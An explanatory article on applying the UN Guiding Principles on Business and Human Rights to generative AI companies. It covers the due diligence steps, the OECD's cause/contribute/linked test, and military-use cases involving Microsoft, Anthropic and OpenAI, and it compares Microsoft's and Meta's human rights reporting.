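# Should AI companies conduct human rights due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles?

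## What the Guiding Principles ask, and the case for applying them to generative AI

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles, each with a commentary, on what governments and companies should do about the harm companies do to people's human rights. John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, drafted them as Special Representative of the UN Secretary-General, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They apply to every company, whatever its size, industry or home country. The central expectation of companies is human rights due diligence, a continuing process of identifying harm to people's rights, acting on it, tracking the results and reporting them.

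Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, became a mass consumer product in late 2022. By June 2023, Amnesty International was calling on its developers, in *Global* (2023), to start due diligence under the Guiding Principles immediately. Amnesty based its case on earlier technology, citing Meta's role in the 2017 ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the use of phone spyware against journalists. It attributed both to the release of disruptive products without serious thought about their social and political effects. Most developers have instead relied on their own responsible-AI principles and safety frameworks.

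### The three pillars

Ruggie's report to the UN Human Rights Council sets out three pillars. The first is states' duty to protect people against human rights abuses by third parties, including companies, through policy, regulation and the courts. The second is companies' responsibility to respect human rights. They should act with due diligence to avoid infringing other people's rights, and should address any adverse impact in which they are involved. An adverse impact is actual or potential harm to someone's enjoyment of a human right. The third pillar is access to remedy, through the courts or other means, for people whose rights a company has harmed.

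Ruggie deliberately chose "duty" for states and "responsibility" for companies, because human rights treaties bind the states that join them, while the responsibility of companies rests on what society expects of them. The United Nations edition of the text states that nothing in it creates new obligations under international law. Nobody can sue a company for breaching a Guiding Principle as such. Some parliaments have written due diligence into national law, but the legal obligation then comes from the statute.

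Companies have the same responsibility to respect human rights even where local law is weak. A chatbot company operating in a country without a privacy statute is still responsible for respecting privacy there. In every country, the responsibility covers at least the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two 1966 covenants that turned it into treaty law, and the core labour standards of the International Labour Organization.

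### Due diligence, step by step

Suppose a company runs a popular chatbot on a model it trained itself. It now plans to offer the chatbot to teenagers in a country where it has never operated, in a language few of its staff speak.

Before due diligence can start, the company needs a policy commitment (Principle 16). Its most senior leaders approve a public statement that the company will respect human rights, spell out what they expect of staff and business partners, and build the commitment into ordinary procedures. The last step is the easiest to skip. If the form a product manager fills in before a launch has no question about harm to people, the statement will not affect the launch.

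Under Principle 17, which Global NAPs reproduces in *Guiding Principle 17*, due diligence should cover harm that a company may cause or contribute to through its own activities, and harm directly linked to its products by its business relationships. The effort should grow with the size of the company and the severity of the risk, and should be ongoing because risks change. BSR, a sustainability consultancy that has applied the process to generative AI, matches the four steps of due diligence to the next four principles: assessing impacts (18), integration and action (19), tracking (20) and communication (21).

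*Assess.* The company works out whose rights the launch could harm, and how badly. This includes people who never use the chatbot, such as those it may make false statements about, those whose personal details may be in the training data, and the contractors who label disturbing text. The company should consult the people at risk, or others who can speak credibly for them, which here means teenagers, parents, teachers and child psychologists in the new country. A team working only in English at head office could easily miss local slang for self-harm that its filter does not catch. The company then ranks the harms by how severe they are for people, rather than for the company. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could undo it. Encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts therefore ranks above getting homework wrong, even if wrong homework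 produces far more complaints. A study like this of one product, market or decision is called a human rights impact assessment. It is one step within due diligence, and the company would have to revisit it when, for instance, it gave the chatbot a memory of past conversations.

*Integrate and act.* The company has to assign the findings to a team with the budget and authority to change the training data, route conversations about suicide to a crisis line, switch off features for younger users or delay the launch. How much it should do about a harm depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it or is only directly linked to it.

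*Track.* The company checks whether its measures worked, using both figures and testimony from the people affected. How often test conversations in the new language still end in dangerous advice, and what teenagers and their parents report, would be more useful than a count of blocked messages, which would show only how often the filter blocks something. Tracking continues after launch. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, gives the example of the clothing company H&M Group, which puts all its AI projects through a checklist and regularly reviews each product once it is in use.

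*Communicate.* The company publishes enough for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate, without endangering the people concerned. The Working Group does not prescribe a form. One of its examples is the food delivery company Just Eat's 2021 collective agreement in Spain, which gave workers the right to information about algorithms and created a commission to supervise changes to them.

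A company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide remedy or cooperate in providing it (Principle 22). If the chatbot falsely tells users that a named teacher has a criminal record, the remedy might be a correction, a block on repeating the claim, an apology and compensation. The teacher also needs somewhere to complain, so a company should set up a grievance mechanism or join one. None of this helps people who never learn that an AI system was involved, so the Working Group treats disclosure as a precondition of remedy.

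### The B-Tech papers of November 2023

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) launched its B-Tech Project in 2019 to work out how the Guiding Principles apply to digital technology. In November 2023 the project published three papers on generative AI: a main paper on responsible development and deployment, a taxonomy of human rights harms, and an overview of company practice. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024), B-Tech developed the papers with support from BSR, Shift (a nonprofit that specialises in the Guiding Principles) and the Initiative itself. The Initiative's members include large technology companies, so the case for applying the Principles to generative AI did not come only from the industry's critics.

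The UN B-Tech Project wrote that AI governance initiatives had tended to leave out the due diligence expectations of the Guiding Principles and of the OECD's parallel guidelines for multinational companies (quoted in Roehrl, *Human rights-based principles for AI governance and business*, 2024). In *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023), the project summarised three recommendations. States and companies should focus on impacts on internationally agreed human rights, because these rights direct attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality and give everyone a shared language. They should use the Guiding Principles to organise governance across the whole value chain, from the suppliers of data and knowledge to the final users. Companies that develop advanced foundation models, the large models on which others build products, should carry out thorough due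 diligence, because everyone further along the chain can then build on it.

The taxonomy sorts the risks by the right at stake. Roehrl lists its ten headings:

- freedom from physical and psychological harm
- equality before the law and protection against discrimination
- privacy
- property
- freedom of thought and belief, which takes in religion, conscience and opinions
- free expression and the ability to obtain information
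- taking part in public affairs
- work and gaining a living
- the rights of the child
- culture, art and science

Generative AI can threaten people's right to be free from physical and psychological harm. B-Tech's main paper lists child sexual abuse material and technology-enabled gender-based violence among its dangers. If a pupil uses an image generator to make a nude picture of a classmate, the victim is not a customer and has not agreed to any terms of service. A developer that studied only its users' experience would miss the harm to her, but an assessment that starts with people's rights should catch it. The harm can also spread beyond the person depicted. In a 2024 series in the online law journal Just Security, Natasha Amlani raised concerns about how AI-made abuse imagery affects the reporting system that child protection depends on, and urged companies to design for safety before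 they launch.

Discrimination, by contrast, may not be visible in any single output. If recruiters ask a chatbot to summarise job applications and it describes women's careers a little less warmly than men's, only a comparison across many applications will reveal the pattern. Guided by the right to non-discrimination, a company would compare outputs about similar people who differ in sex, race or another protected ground. The company opening in a new country should also compare outputs across languages. The Working Group observed that most AI systems are trained using parameters in English and are less accurate in other languages.

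Freedom of thought is the hardest of these to apply. The Working Group cites the taxonomy for the concern that companies whose business is collecting and selling consumer data increasingly influence what people think and buy. A chatbot that slipped a sponsor's product into advice about depression would raise that concern acutely. International law allows some limits on expressing a thought but none on holding one. But the law is largely unsettled on how much commercial persuasion amounts to interference, so the taxonomy identifies the problem without providing a test for it.

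It is also incomplete. None of the ten headings covers the environment, although in 2025 the Working Group counted AI's water and energy use among the threats to the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment.

B-Tech singles out the developers of foundation models because their choice of training data, the tests they run before release and the behaviour they build into the model carry over into every product made from it. A small firm that rents the model can neither inspect those choices nor reverse them. Mark Hodge of Shift therefore asked Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic to take the lead, according to Sustainable Brands' report from a UN forum, but he added that the whole value chain, including investors, should act. Action by the rest of the chain matters because the developer of a general-purpose model does not choose its uses in advance, so early due diligence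 can miss some of them. Pria Chetty, who directs the think tank Research ICT Africa, argued to a UN panel in July 2026 that a product can comply fully where it was designed and still fail the community that receives it. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) records the panellists' view that due diligence on products bound for Africa, Asia and Latin America tends to become a compliance exercise, finished before the product arrives.

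### What UN bodies have added since

B-Tech has since moved from arguing for applying the Guiding Principles to writing guidance on how to do so. Its *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation* takes lawmakers through four stages: defining the problem, finding the gaps in existing law, choosing a mix of binding and voluntary measures, and designing oversight. B-Tech has also produced a toolkit for companies on human rights across the AI life cycle, and in July 2026 it was still working on a guide to due diligence for individual products.

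The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* summarises a report that the UN human rights office presented to the Human Rights Council in 2025. The report applies the Guiding Principles to companies that design and develop AI as well as to those that use it. It recommends that states require due diligence throughout the AI life cycle, and it points out that the workers who prepare training data often face exploitative conditions. The office's 2026 report is mainly about the obligations of states. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office wants due diligence to catch collective and cumulative harm, and wants states not to deploy certain systems when nobody can reduce the risk effectively.

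The Working Group, a panel of independent experts, drew on more than 75 written submissions for its 2025 report, which addresses states and businesses that buy and deploy AI systems without developing any. The report deals mostly with "narrow AI", systems built for specific tasks. It does not directly cover development, for which it refers readers to B-Tech, but it does state that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life cycle. The report's scope therefore does not exempt developers from that responsibility, though the report gives them little guidance on how to meet it.

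The report looks at developers from their customers' side. Many businesses told the Working Group that they had barely begun to identify the human rights impacts of the AI they use. The group advised them to demand documentation from suppliers, and to do so together, since one customer rarely has much influence over a large developer. This advice works only if the developer has documentation to give them. A retailer can run some tests of how its chatbot behaves with distressed teenagers, but it cannot reconstruct what went into the training data.

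Support from the UN's political bodies is broader and vaguer. Two General Assembly resolutions, from December 2023 and March 2024, link AI to human rights and refer to the Guiding Principles, but Roehrl notes that they do not endorse the Principles or adapt them to AI. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI said that AI governance should be based on the UN Charter and international human rights law, which leaves the duties of individual companies open.

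### Human rights law or company ethics

The usual alternative is a set of ethical principles, such as fairness and transparency, that a company adopts voluntarily. The Working Group cited more than 50 AI governance initiatives based on ethics, responsibility or safety, and blamed inconsistent regulation on the lack of agreement about what "ethics" means. CircleID's *What Would a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance Look Like* (2023) made a similar complaint about the frameworks that governments were then proposing. Just Security's *Introducing the Symposium on AI and Human Rights* (2024), which opened the series that includes Amlani's essay, objected that statements about "responsible" AI too often are hard to put into practice or overlook the full range of uses.

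UN special rapporteurs, independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints to follow specific rights or themes, had made this argument before chatbots became popular. David Kaye, then rapporteur on freedom of expression, told the General Assembly in a 2018 report that ethics could help with specific problems in AI but could not replace human rights. He added that enthusiasm for ethics often implied resistance to regulation. Philip Alston, then rapporteur on extreme poverty, complained in a 2019 report on digital welfare systems that large technology companies operated almost free of human rights constraints.

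One argument for this approach is that human rights are better defined than company principles. A company can define "fairness" however it likes and revise the definition next year, but it cannot amend the treaties and decades of rulings that define non-discrimination. Stanford HAI's *Where Generative AI Meets Human Rights* quotes a speaker who called human rights the one cross-cutting set of laws already in place. Another argument concerns whose interests count. In Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, human rights advocates Marlena Wisniak and Matt Mahmoudi contended that interest in generative AI had moved the debate from real-world harm to "existential risk", echoing the industry's own story. They wanted governance grounded in human rights law because it already gives people substantive and procedural protection. Rights also give people a claim when a company violates them, which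 a statement of values does not.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics incorporates human rights, and the staffing company Adecco refers to the Guiding Principles in its responsible-AI principles. Companies can also use rights language to argue in their own favor. In the same Just Security series, Sarah Shirazyan and Miranda Sissons, both of Meta, described how AI can advance freedom of expression and access for disabled people. They may well be right, but under the Guiding Principles, doing good in one place does not offset harm elsewhere, and a company has not begun due diligence if it lists only the benefits.

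A more basic objection is that human rights treaties bind states, so "human rights law" is the wrong name for anything a company must obey. This is legally correct, though advocates sometimes blur the point. The Just Security editors, for instance, wrote that governments and corporations alike have a duty to respect human rights, which goes further than Ruggie did. The Guiding Principles take their content from the treaties but rest on a social expectation rather than a legal duty. Where no statute applies, a company can therefore ignore them about as safely as it can ignore its own ethics code. But the company does not control the Guiding Principles, so outsiders can judge its conduct by a standard it did not write. The lack of legal force also makes the promised claim to remedy weaker than it looks. The Working Group found that existing remedy mechanisms often lack resources and enforcement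 powers, and it recommended shifting the burden of proof in cases of AI harm to companies and public authorities.

Engineers have a different complaint, which is that they cannot work out what to build from broad rights. The right to privacy does not specify how many days the chatbot company may keep a teenager's conversations. Rights also conflict with each other. A strict filter that stops the chatbot from discussing sex with minors will also block sexual health advice, and an age check that protects children collects identity documents from everyone else.

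The best reply is that due diligence exists to turn rights into specifications. Runyon (2026) argues in *Human Layer of AI* that policy and engineering teams should own safeguards jointly and translate ideals such as fairness into concrete requirements. Chetty would write human rights obligations into the technical and performance specifications that product teams already produce. When rights conflict, BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) offers practitioners a method for handling trade-offs. This answers much of the complaint, since "do not harm children" is no vaguer a starting point than "be fair", and due diligence at least requires a team to consult children.

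Ranking harms by severity helps the chatbot company decide what to fix first, but it does not establish how many failures in a thousand test conversations would be too many to launch. The Working Group saw a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, which requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights but gives them no clearly defined red lines to apply afterwards. It proposed red lines of its own, including mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring. A ban on these uses gives a clear answer to a police force deciding what to buy. The developer of a general-purpose model can forbid its customers these uses, but it still has to decide how well the model must behave in all the uses that are not banned.

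## How responsibility is assigned when others misuse a model

A developer can forbid mass surveillance in its terms of service and later find that a customer has used its model for it. Under the Guiding Principles, the developer can be responsible even when a customer did the harm, but it is not responsible for everything its customers do. Its responsibility depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it or is only directly linked to it.

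### Cause, contribute and directly linked

| Involvement | When it applies | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company's own conduct produces the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and repair any that has occurred |
| Contribute | The company's conduct combines with someone else's to produce the harm, or substantially helps or encourages another party to do it | End its own part, repair that part, and use leverage to reduce the remaining risk |
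| Directly linked | A business partner does the harm, in connection with the company's products, services or operations | Use leverage to get the partner to prevent or reduce the harm |

Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of the party doing the harm. It may come from a contract, the promise of future business or the power to withdraw a service. A company with too little leverage should try to build more, for example by working with other suppliers.

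Suppose a tutoring firm rents the model behind the teenagers' chatbot. If the developer's own chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, the developer causes the harm. If the tutoring firm's version does so because the developer let customers switch off the crisis-line feature, the developer has probably contributed. If the tutoring firm secretly sells its pupils' conversations to advertisers, the developer is at most directly linked. It should then press the firm to stop and to compensate the pupils, but it does not have to compensate them itself. The distinction between contributing and being directly linked therefore matters a great deal to victims, and companies have a financial reason to classify themselves as only directly linked.

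The fullest official attempt to apply the test to AI comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026. The guidance builds on the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which are aligned with the Guiding Principles. It is voluntary for companies, although governments have committed to promote the due diligence framework behind it. It addresses three groups:

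- suppliers of inputs such as data, code, computing power, hardware and finance
- companies that design, build, test, deploy or operate AI systems, including those that distribute open-source systems
- companies in any industry that use AI in their operations, products or services

One company can belong to several groups. The groups it belongs to affect which checks make sense for it, but do not determine how it is involved in a particular harm. For example, a data supplier can cause harm to its own workers, while the developer that buys the data is directly linked to that harm.

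### How the facts change the answer

In one of the OECD's scenarios, Company V trains a generative model partly on private information that users give when they subscribe or type prompts. It does not properly tell them about this, and it fails to stop the model from leaking the information in its outputs. Company V causes the harm to their privacy, even though someone has to type the prompt that brings the information out, because it collected the data and did not protect it.

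Company X sells software that monitors workers through cameras, emails, laptop programs and internal messages, and flags behaviour such as fatigue or frequent complaints about the employer. Its customer, Company A, has reportedly been in trouble for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their consent. A buys the software for a warehouse and uses the results to help decide whom to dismiss for organising a union. The OECD concludes that X contributed to the harm because the software's intended use was likely to lead to harm, X had not built in sufficient safeguards, and A's record made the harm more likely.

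X also gives a university access to the same software for a study of productivity. The university goes beyond the study and uses the software to monitor its own staff without their consent. Although the same safeguards are missing, this time the OECD finds that X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the stated purpose was unlikely to hurt anyone and the university was not a foreseeably high-risk customer.

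The verdict in the university case is lenient, because universities are also employers and might well use a staff-monitoring tool on their own staff. The OECD does not say what X should do next, but under the OECD's definitions X would still be directly linked to the harm, so it should use its leverage once it learns of the harm.

A company's involvement in a harm can also deepen over time, so a developer has to keep assessing it after the sale. Company Y buys labelled medical images to train a system that detects skin cancer. The supplier's workers suffer psychologically from labelling graphic pictures and get no support. Y is directly linked to the harm, but if it keeps buying the images and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm. By the same reasoning, X could not renew the university's licence after a complaint from staff and still claim ignorance.

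### Which harms come first

The developer of a general-purpose model may be linked to harm by hundreds or thousands of customers, and it cannot investigate them all at once. The OECD tells companies to start with the most significant risks, judged by severity and likelihood. As in the Guiding Principles, the OECD judges severity by how grave the harm is (scale), how widely it reaches (scope) and whether it can be undone (irremediability). One of its examples of scale is an AI system that determines the length of prison sentences. Biased recommendations that deprive thousands of families of welfare payments illustrate scope, and a chatbot that advises a user to self-harm illustrates irremediability.

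Evidence that harm is likely could be many reports of people misusing similar systems, or a fifth of a chatbot's users complaining about violent content.

The OECD offers no formula for weighing a severe but unlikely harm against a mild but common one. The developer should show that it is monitoring both and has a process for responding to whichever it considers more significant at the time. This leaves the developer a lot of discretion, which the OECD tries to limit by asking developers to consult the people at risk and explain their priorities publicly.

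The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group that works across Southeast Asia, rejects the whole approach. In *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the group's digital rights adviser, Jean Linis-Dinco, argued that the language of risk turns violations into probabilities, which companies can manage, mitigate or even accept for the sake of a better future. She also objected to the guidance's promise that responsible AI brings competitive advantage, because it puts the company's interests ahead of who gets hurt.

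This objection depends partly on the meaning of "risk", which the OECD uses for the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society, rather than to the company's profits. Ranking harms only determines which ones a company addresses first, and once it has dealt with the worst, it should move on to the lesser ones. If it has caused or contributed to actual harm, it owes remedy even if that harm once seemed improbable.

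But Linis-Dinco has some support in the text. The OECD suggests that companies set "risk-tolerance thresholds", and it describes due diligence as a standard of improvement, not of perfection. A company that tolerates one dangerous answer in ten thousand has accepted that some users will receive one. Companies probably cannot release a general-purpose model without accepting some such rate, and the risk would exist even if they refused to estimate it. The objection would be stronger if it focused on who sets the threshold, because the people who bear the risk cannot veto it.

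### General-purpose models

Unlike Company X's software, a general-purpose model has no single obvious purpose, so its developer's ability to foresee and address misuse depends heavily on how people access the model.

In a variation on the earlier example, the pupil makes a nude picture of a classmate with an online image generator, under a false name. The developer knows nothing about this pupil, but it can foresee the misuse because others have misused such tools in the same way. It has little leverage over the pupil, who can open a new account, but it has strong control over the product because it runs the model on its own servers and can filter requests, cap the number of images and suspend accounts. A developer that launched the generator with no filter for sexual images of real people would struggle to deny that it had contributed to the harm.

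Business customers are identifiable, sign contracts and often have a record that a developer can check. The OECD suggests that suppliers set criteria for flagging high-risk sales and investigate those before approving them, so that low-risk sales can go ahead without much delay. A recruitment firm with a history of discrimination claims might get a closer look than a bakery that wants help with its newsletter. The developer can write conditions into the contract, and after the sale it can still withhold updates, technical support or access to its servers. These are the strongest forms of leverage a developer has, provided it learns of the misuse. It may not learn of it when it sells through a reseller, which is why the OECD wants sales partners to report risks too.

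A developer loses almost all its leverage when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, for anyone to download and run. It cannot see what people then do with the model or cut off their access. It can attach a licence, but the OECD acknowledges that licences may be difficult to enforce for fully downloadable systems. The guidance expressly covers open-source distribution, so publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from it. The developer has to do nearly all its work before release, when it can still test for foreseeable misuse, remove dangerous material from the training data, or give access in stages.

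Developers can fairly object that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. A model that can summarise a cookery book can also summarise a police file on dissidents. If developers were expected to foresee every such use, they would be judged to have contributed to almost every harm involving their models, unless they stopped releasing them.

The OECD asks for less than that, saying companies should consider the intended purpose and any misuse that is *reasonably* foreseeable. The university scenario shows that a customer's unexpected conduct can limit a supplier's responsibility. Developers can also narrow the range of uses they have to foresee by prohibiting particular applications, restricting features, limiting the volume of outputs and checking who their customers are. A developer that sells to anyone, for any purpose, without checks has a weak defence if it claims ignorance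 of misuse, because it chose to know little.

The OECD also names foundation models as possible "control points", places in a value chain where a few companies deal with many others and have unusual visibility or leverage. This advice is for other companies, which can save effort by checking whether the companies at a control point are doing their own due diligence. It doesn't add to developers' responsibilities, but it makes it harder for them to argue that responsibility should fall mainly on the thousands of firms further along the chain, most of which can see and change far less.

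To detect misuse, a developer may have to inspect what its customers type, which can intrude on their right to privacy. Microsoft faced this problem with a customer whose actions could determine whether people lived or died.

### Military customers

Governments are difficult customers because they can keep their activities secret and can often find another supplier. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, criticised the OECD's guidance for not addressing governments as users of AI and, in repressive states, potential misusers. The Guiding Principles contain no exception for state customers, and they call for heightened due diligence in conflict zones. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* compares Microsoft, Anthropic and the data-analysis company Palantir against that standard.

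#### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its AI or Azure cloud service to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what happened in the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. The finding therefore did not cover activity in either place.

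On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a much more specific allegation. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) summarises the allegation as being that the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 had used Azure to store and process vast quantities of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

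For that review, Microsoft examined its own business records, such as financial statements and emails, but not the ministry's data. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

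Microsoft used its leverage, but the effect on the surveillance is less clear. According to the Guardian report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper. A supplier acting alone can stop its own product from being used for abuse, but it cannot stop the customer from going to a competitor. The OECD's advice to build leverage jointly, within the limits of competition law, would matter most in a market like this one, with a few large suppliers.

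Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026), six months after shareholders had voted down a proposal for an assessment of its due diligence. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the September findings unchanged and set out five areas of reform:

- stronger human rights checks before it signs national security contracts
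- closer oversight of how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries
- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use as circumstances change, with more attention to conflict zones
- clearer guidance for employees on those policies
- a new channel, open to anonymous reports, for concerns about how Microsoft develops or deploys technology

The first and third should help Microsoft foresee misuse, and the last may give it information missing from its records. None of the five provides anything for the Palestinians whose calls the unit allegedly stored. Whether Microsoft owes them remedy depends on whether it contributed to the surveillance or was only directly linked to it, and Microsoft does not say which in its summary.

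There is a reasonable case that Microsoft contributed to the harm. Storage on this scale would be substantial help, and an intelligence agency at war is a foreseeably high-risk customer. In Microsoft's favour, cloud storage is an ordinary product, the company's terms forbade this use, and it acted within two months of the Guardian's report. Nobody outside the Israeli military has examined the data that might decide the question, a gap that The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* also criticised. In a letter of 7 May 2026, EFF, a US digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and three other organisations in asking Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings and suspend business relationships tied to serious abuses. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services, including translation.

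#### Anthropic, OpenAI and the US military

Microsoft could switch its service off, but the dispute between Anthropic and the US government in early 2026 raised doubts about whether a developer can hold a military customer to agreed limits while the service is running. Anthropic had set contractual limits on the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amnesty International's briefing *Unlawful by design* states that the government ignored these limits, and that reports then emerged in February that the US military had used Claude in its joint strikes with Israel on Iran.

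Limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons might not have prevented the harm critics fear most, even if the government had observed them. Helping officers choose targets abroad is not domestic surveillance, and a weapon is not fully autonomous if a person approves each strike. A developer could therefore contribute to unlawful killings even when both limits are respected. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), issued in June with other organisations and individuals, argues that human approval can become a formality when software generates targets very quickly.

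The signatories cite Anthropic's standoff as evidence that companies may have little control once they have signed a military contract. They also point to reports that Google and Amazon had suspended their terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government, which would mean giving up leverage in advance. They conclude that a company unable to prevent or mitigate such abuses must not enter into the contract or fulfil it. The OECD, by contrast, treats ending a relationship as a last resort. It prefers that a company stay if it has a realistic prospect of improving matters, but accepts that severe harm can justify leaving. Because few harms are more severe than unlawful killing, the two positions are closer on military targeting than they first seem, though they still differ over how much evidence of abuse a company needs before it refuses to supply.

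On 5 May 2026 Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic asking about their human rights policies and practices on military uses of generative AI. OpenAI (2026) replied a week later, arguing that military use of AI is increasingly unavoidable and that the focus should therefore be on limiting the harm. It listed three red lines in its agreement with the US Department of War: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. It also promised that technical guardrails would refuse or redirect prohibited requests and that embedded staff would provide oversight.

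The guardrails and staff sensibly address the weakness of contracts, because they could let OpenAI notice and obstruct a breach. But the red lines don't cover all the rights at stake. A ban on *domestic* surveillance does not protect people in other countries, and the alleged victims in the Microsoft case are foreigners under surveillance. OpenAI separately prohibits illegal uses, including war crimes. It says it will work with the Department to remediate any violation it finds, but does not say when it would suspend the service. The letter also does not mention the Guiding Principles, a human rights impact assessment or remedy for people harmed.

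Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published OpenAI's letter. This leaves outsiders with less to judge than OpenAI gave them, though Anthropic may have done due diligence on its military work.

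## What AI companies do now, and how it compares

Microsoft and Meta have both committed to the Guiding Principles and publish annual human rights reports, so they offer the best view of how a large AI company conducts due diligence.

### Microsoft

Microsoft says in its *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025) that it follows the Guiding Principles on policy, due diligence, consultation and remedy. A board committee reviews human rights risks, and a council of outside experts has advised senior leaders since 2018.

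Microsoft also commissioned a human rights impact assessment of AI in 2018. Microsoft says the assessment laid the foundation for its responsible-AI programme, which began a year later with a central office and an internal standard for product teams. If so, the assessment changed how Microsoft governs all its AI products, though Microsoft does not name a product that changed because of it.

In 2023 the law firm Foley Hoag assessed the cloud and AI services that Microsoft licensed to US law enforcement. Microsoft commissioned the study, whose executive summary calls the company "a human rights leader among technology companies". Open MIC, a shareholder advocacy group that the assessors had interviewed, argued in *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* that the study fell short of the Guiding Principles.

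Microsoft commissioned two more assessments in 2024, one of its whole value chain and one of generative AI, and published an executive summary of each. Its annual report gives few of the findings. Microsoft says the two studies confirmed that its policies address its most serious risks and helped it see where to strengthen governance, training and consultation. The value-chain study produced five priorities: accessibility, digital safety and privacy, responsible AI, labour rights and employee wellbeing, and responsible sourcing. "Responsible AI" is the name of a company programme, so listing it as a priority gives little idea of who might be harmed. If Microsoft had listed discrimination by hiring tools instead, outsiders could ask next year whether the company had reduced it.

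Microsoft's product controls are more specific. The company requires a special review when the foreseeable use or misuse of an AI system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights. It also limits who can use its facial recognition, its voice-imitation product, and the setting that gives customers full control of the safety filters on OpenAI's models. For example, a tutoring firm would need Microsoft's approval to control those filters fully in a chatbot for teenagers.

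Due diligence most clearly affects what Microsoft sells when the company opens data centres. Before opening one in a new country, Microsoft studies the human rights risks there, and it may then decide not to offer certain services or technologies, or not to serve certain types of customer. In some places it serves only business customers, or stores data outside the country. These decisions affect where Microsoft stores data and whom it serves, but they have little bearing on how a generative model behaves.

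Microsoft says it tracks whether it has carried out the measures its assessments recommend. That is useful, but a company can carry out every measure without reducing the harm. A shareholder proposal from IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group, asks Microsoft's board to report publicly on whether the company's due diligence is effective at preventing, identifying and addressing customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services.

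### Meta

Meta lists its risks more clearly than Microsoft does, but the list is old. Meta's *Human rights report* (2026), published in August and covering 2025, is based on a company-wide risk assessment from 2022. That assessment named eight areas of concern, including free expression, privacy, non-discrimination and the right to health. It predates Meta's first Llama language model, released in 2023, and generative AI has been one of the biggest changes to the company's risks.

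Meta has put its AI measures under the existing categories. Under the right to health, it lists designing its AI products to respond safely when teenagers ask about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Under privacy, it lists its lawsuit against the company behind CrushAI, an app that makes nude images of people without their consent. Both measures address serious harms, but Meta gives no figures beside them to show whether they worked, such as how often its chatbot still gives a suicidal teenager a dangerous answer.

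Meta says it filtered the training data for Llama 4, released in 2025, and added safeguards to the model and the systems around it, but it does not mention a human rights impact assessment of the model. It comes closest when it discusses Private Processing, a technology that lets its AI assistant summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them. Meta refers readers to its earlier due diligence on the benefits of encryption, but does not say that this work led to the feature. In the AI chapters of their latest reports, neither Meta nor Microsoft traces a change in a named generative AI product to an impact assessment. Such changes may have happened, but the companies have published very little evidence of them.

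Meta has been more open about its moderation of posts than about Llama. BSR examined how the company had handled content about Israel and Palestine, and published its method and findings. Meta has kept reporting on what it did in response, most recently in its *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025), so readers can compare BSR's advice with Meta's actions. Nothing about generative AI prevents Meta from doing the same for Llama.

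Critics have called Meta's annual human rights reports late and thin. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, noted that the report on 2024 did not appear until December 2025, and called much of it outdated because Meta had changed its content policies in the meantime. Meta (2025) acknowledged that the report left out the January 2025 changes. Manushya Foundation's *Meta's Yet Another PR Stunt* described the section on AI as a sales pitch for investors. The latest report is still open to that criticism, since its chapter on innovation opens with the benefits of smart glasses for disabled people, which may be real but are not an account of harm.

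### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

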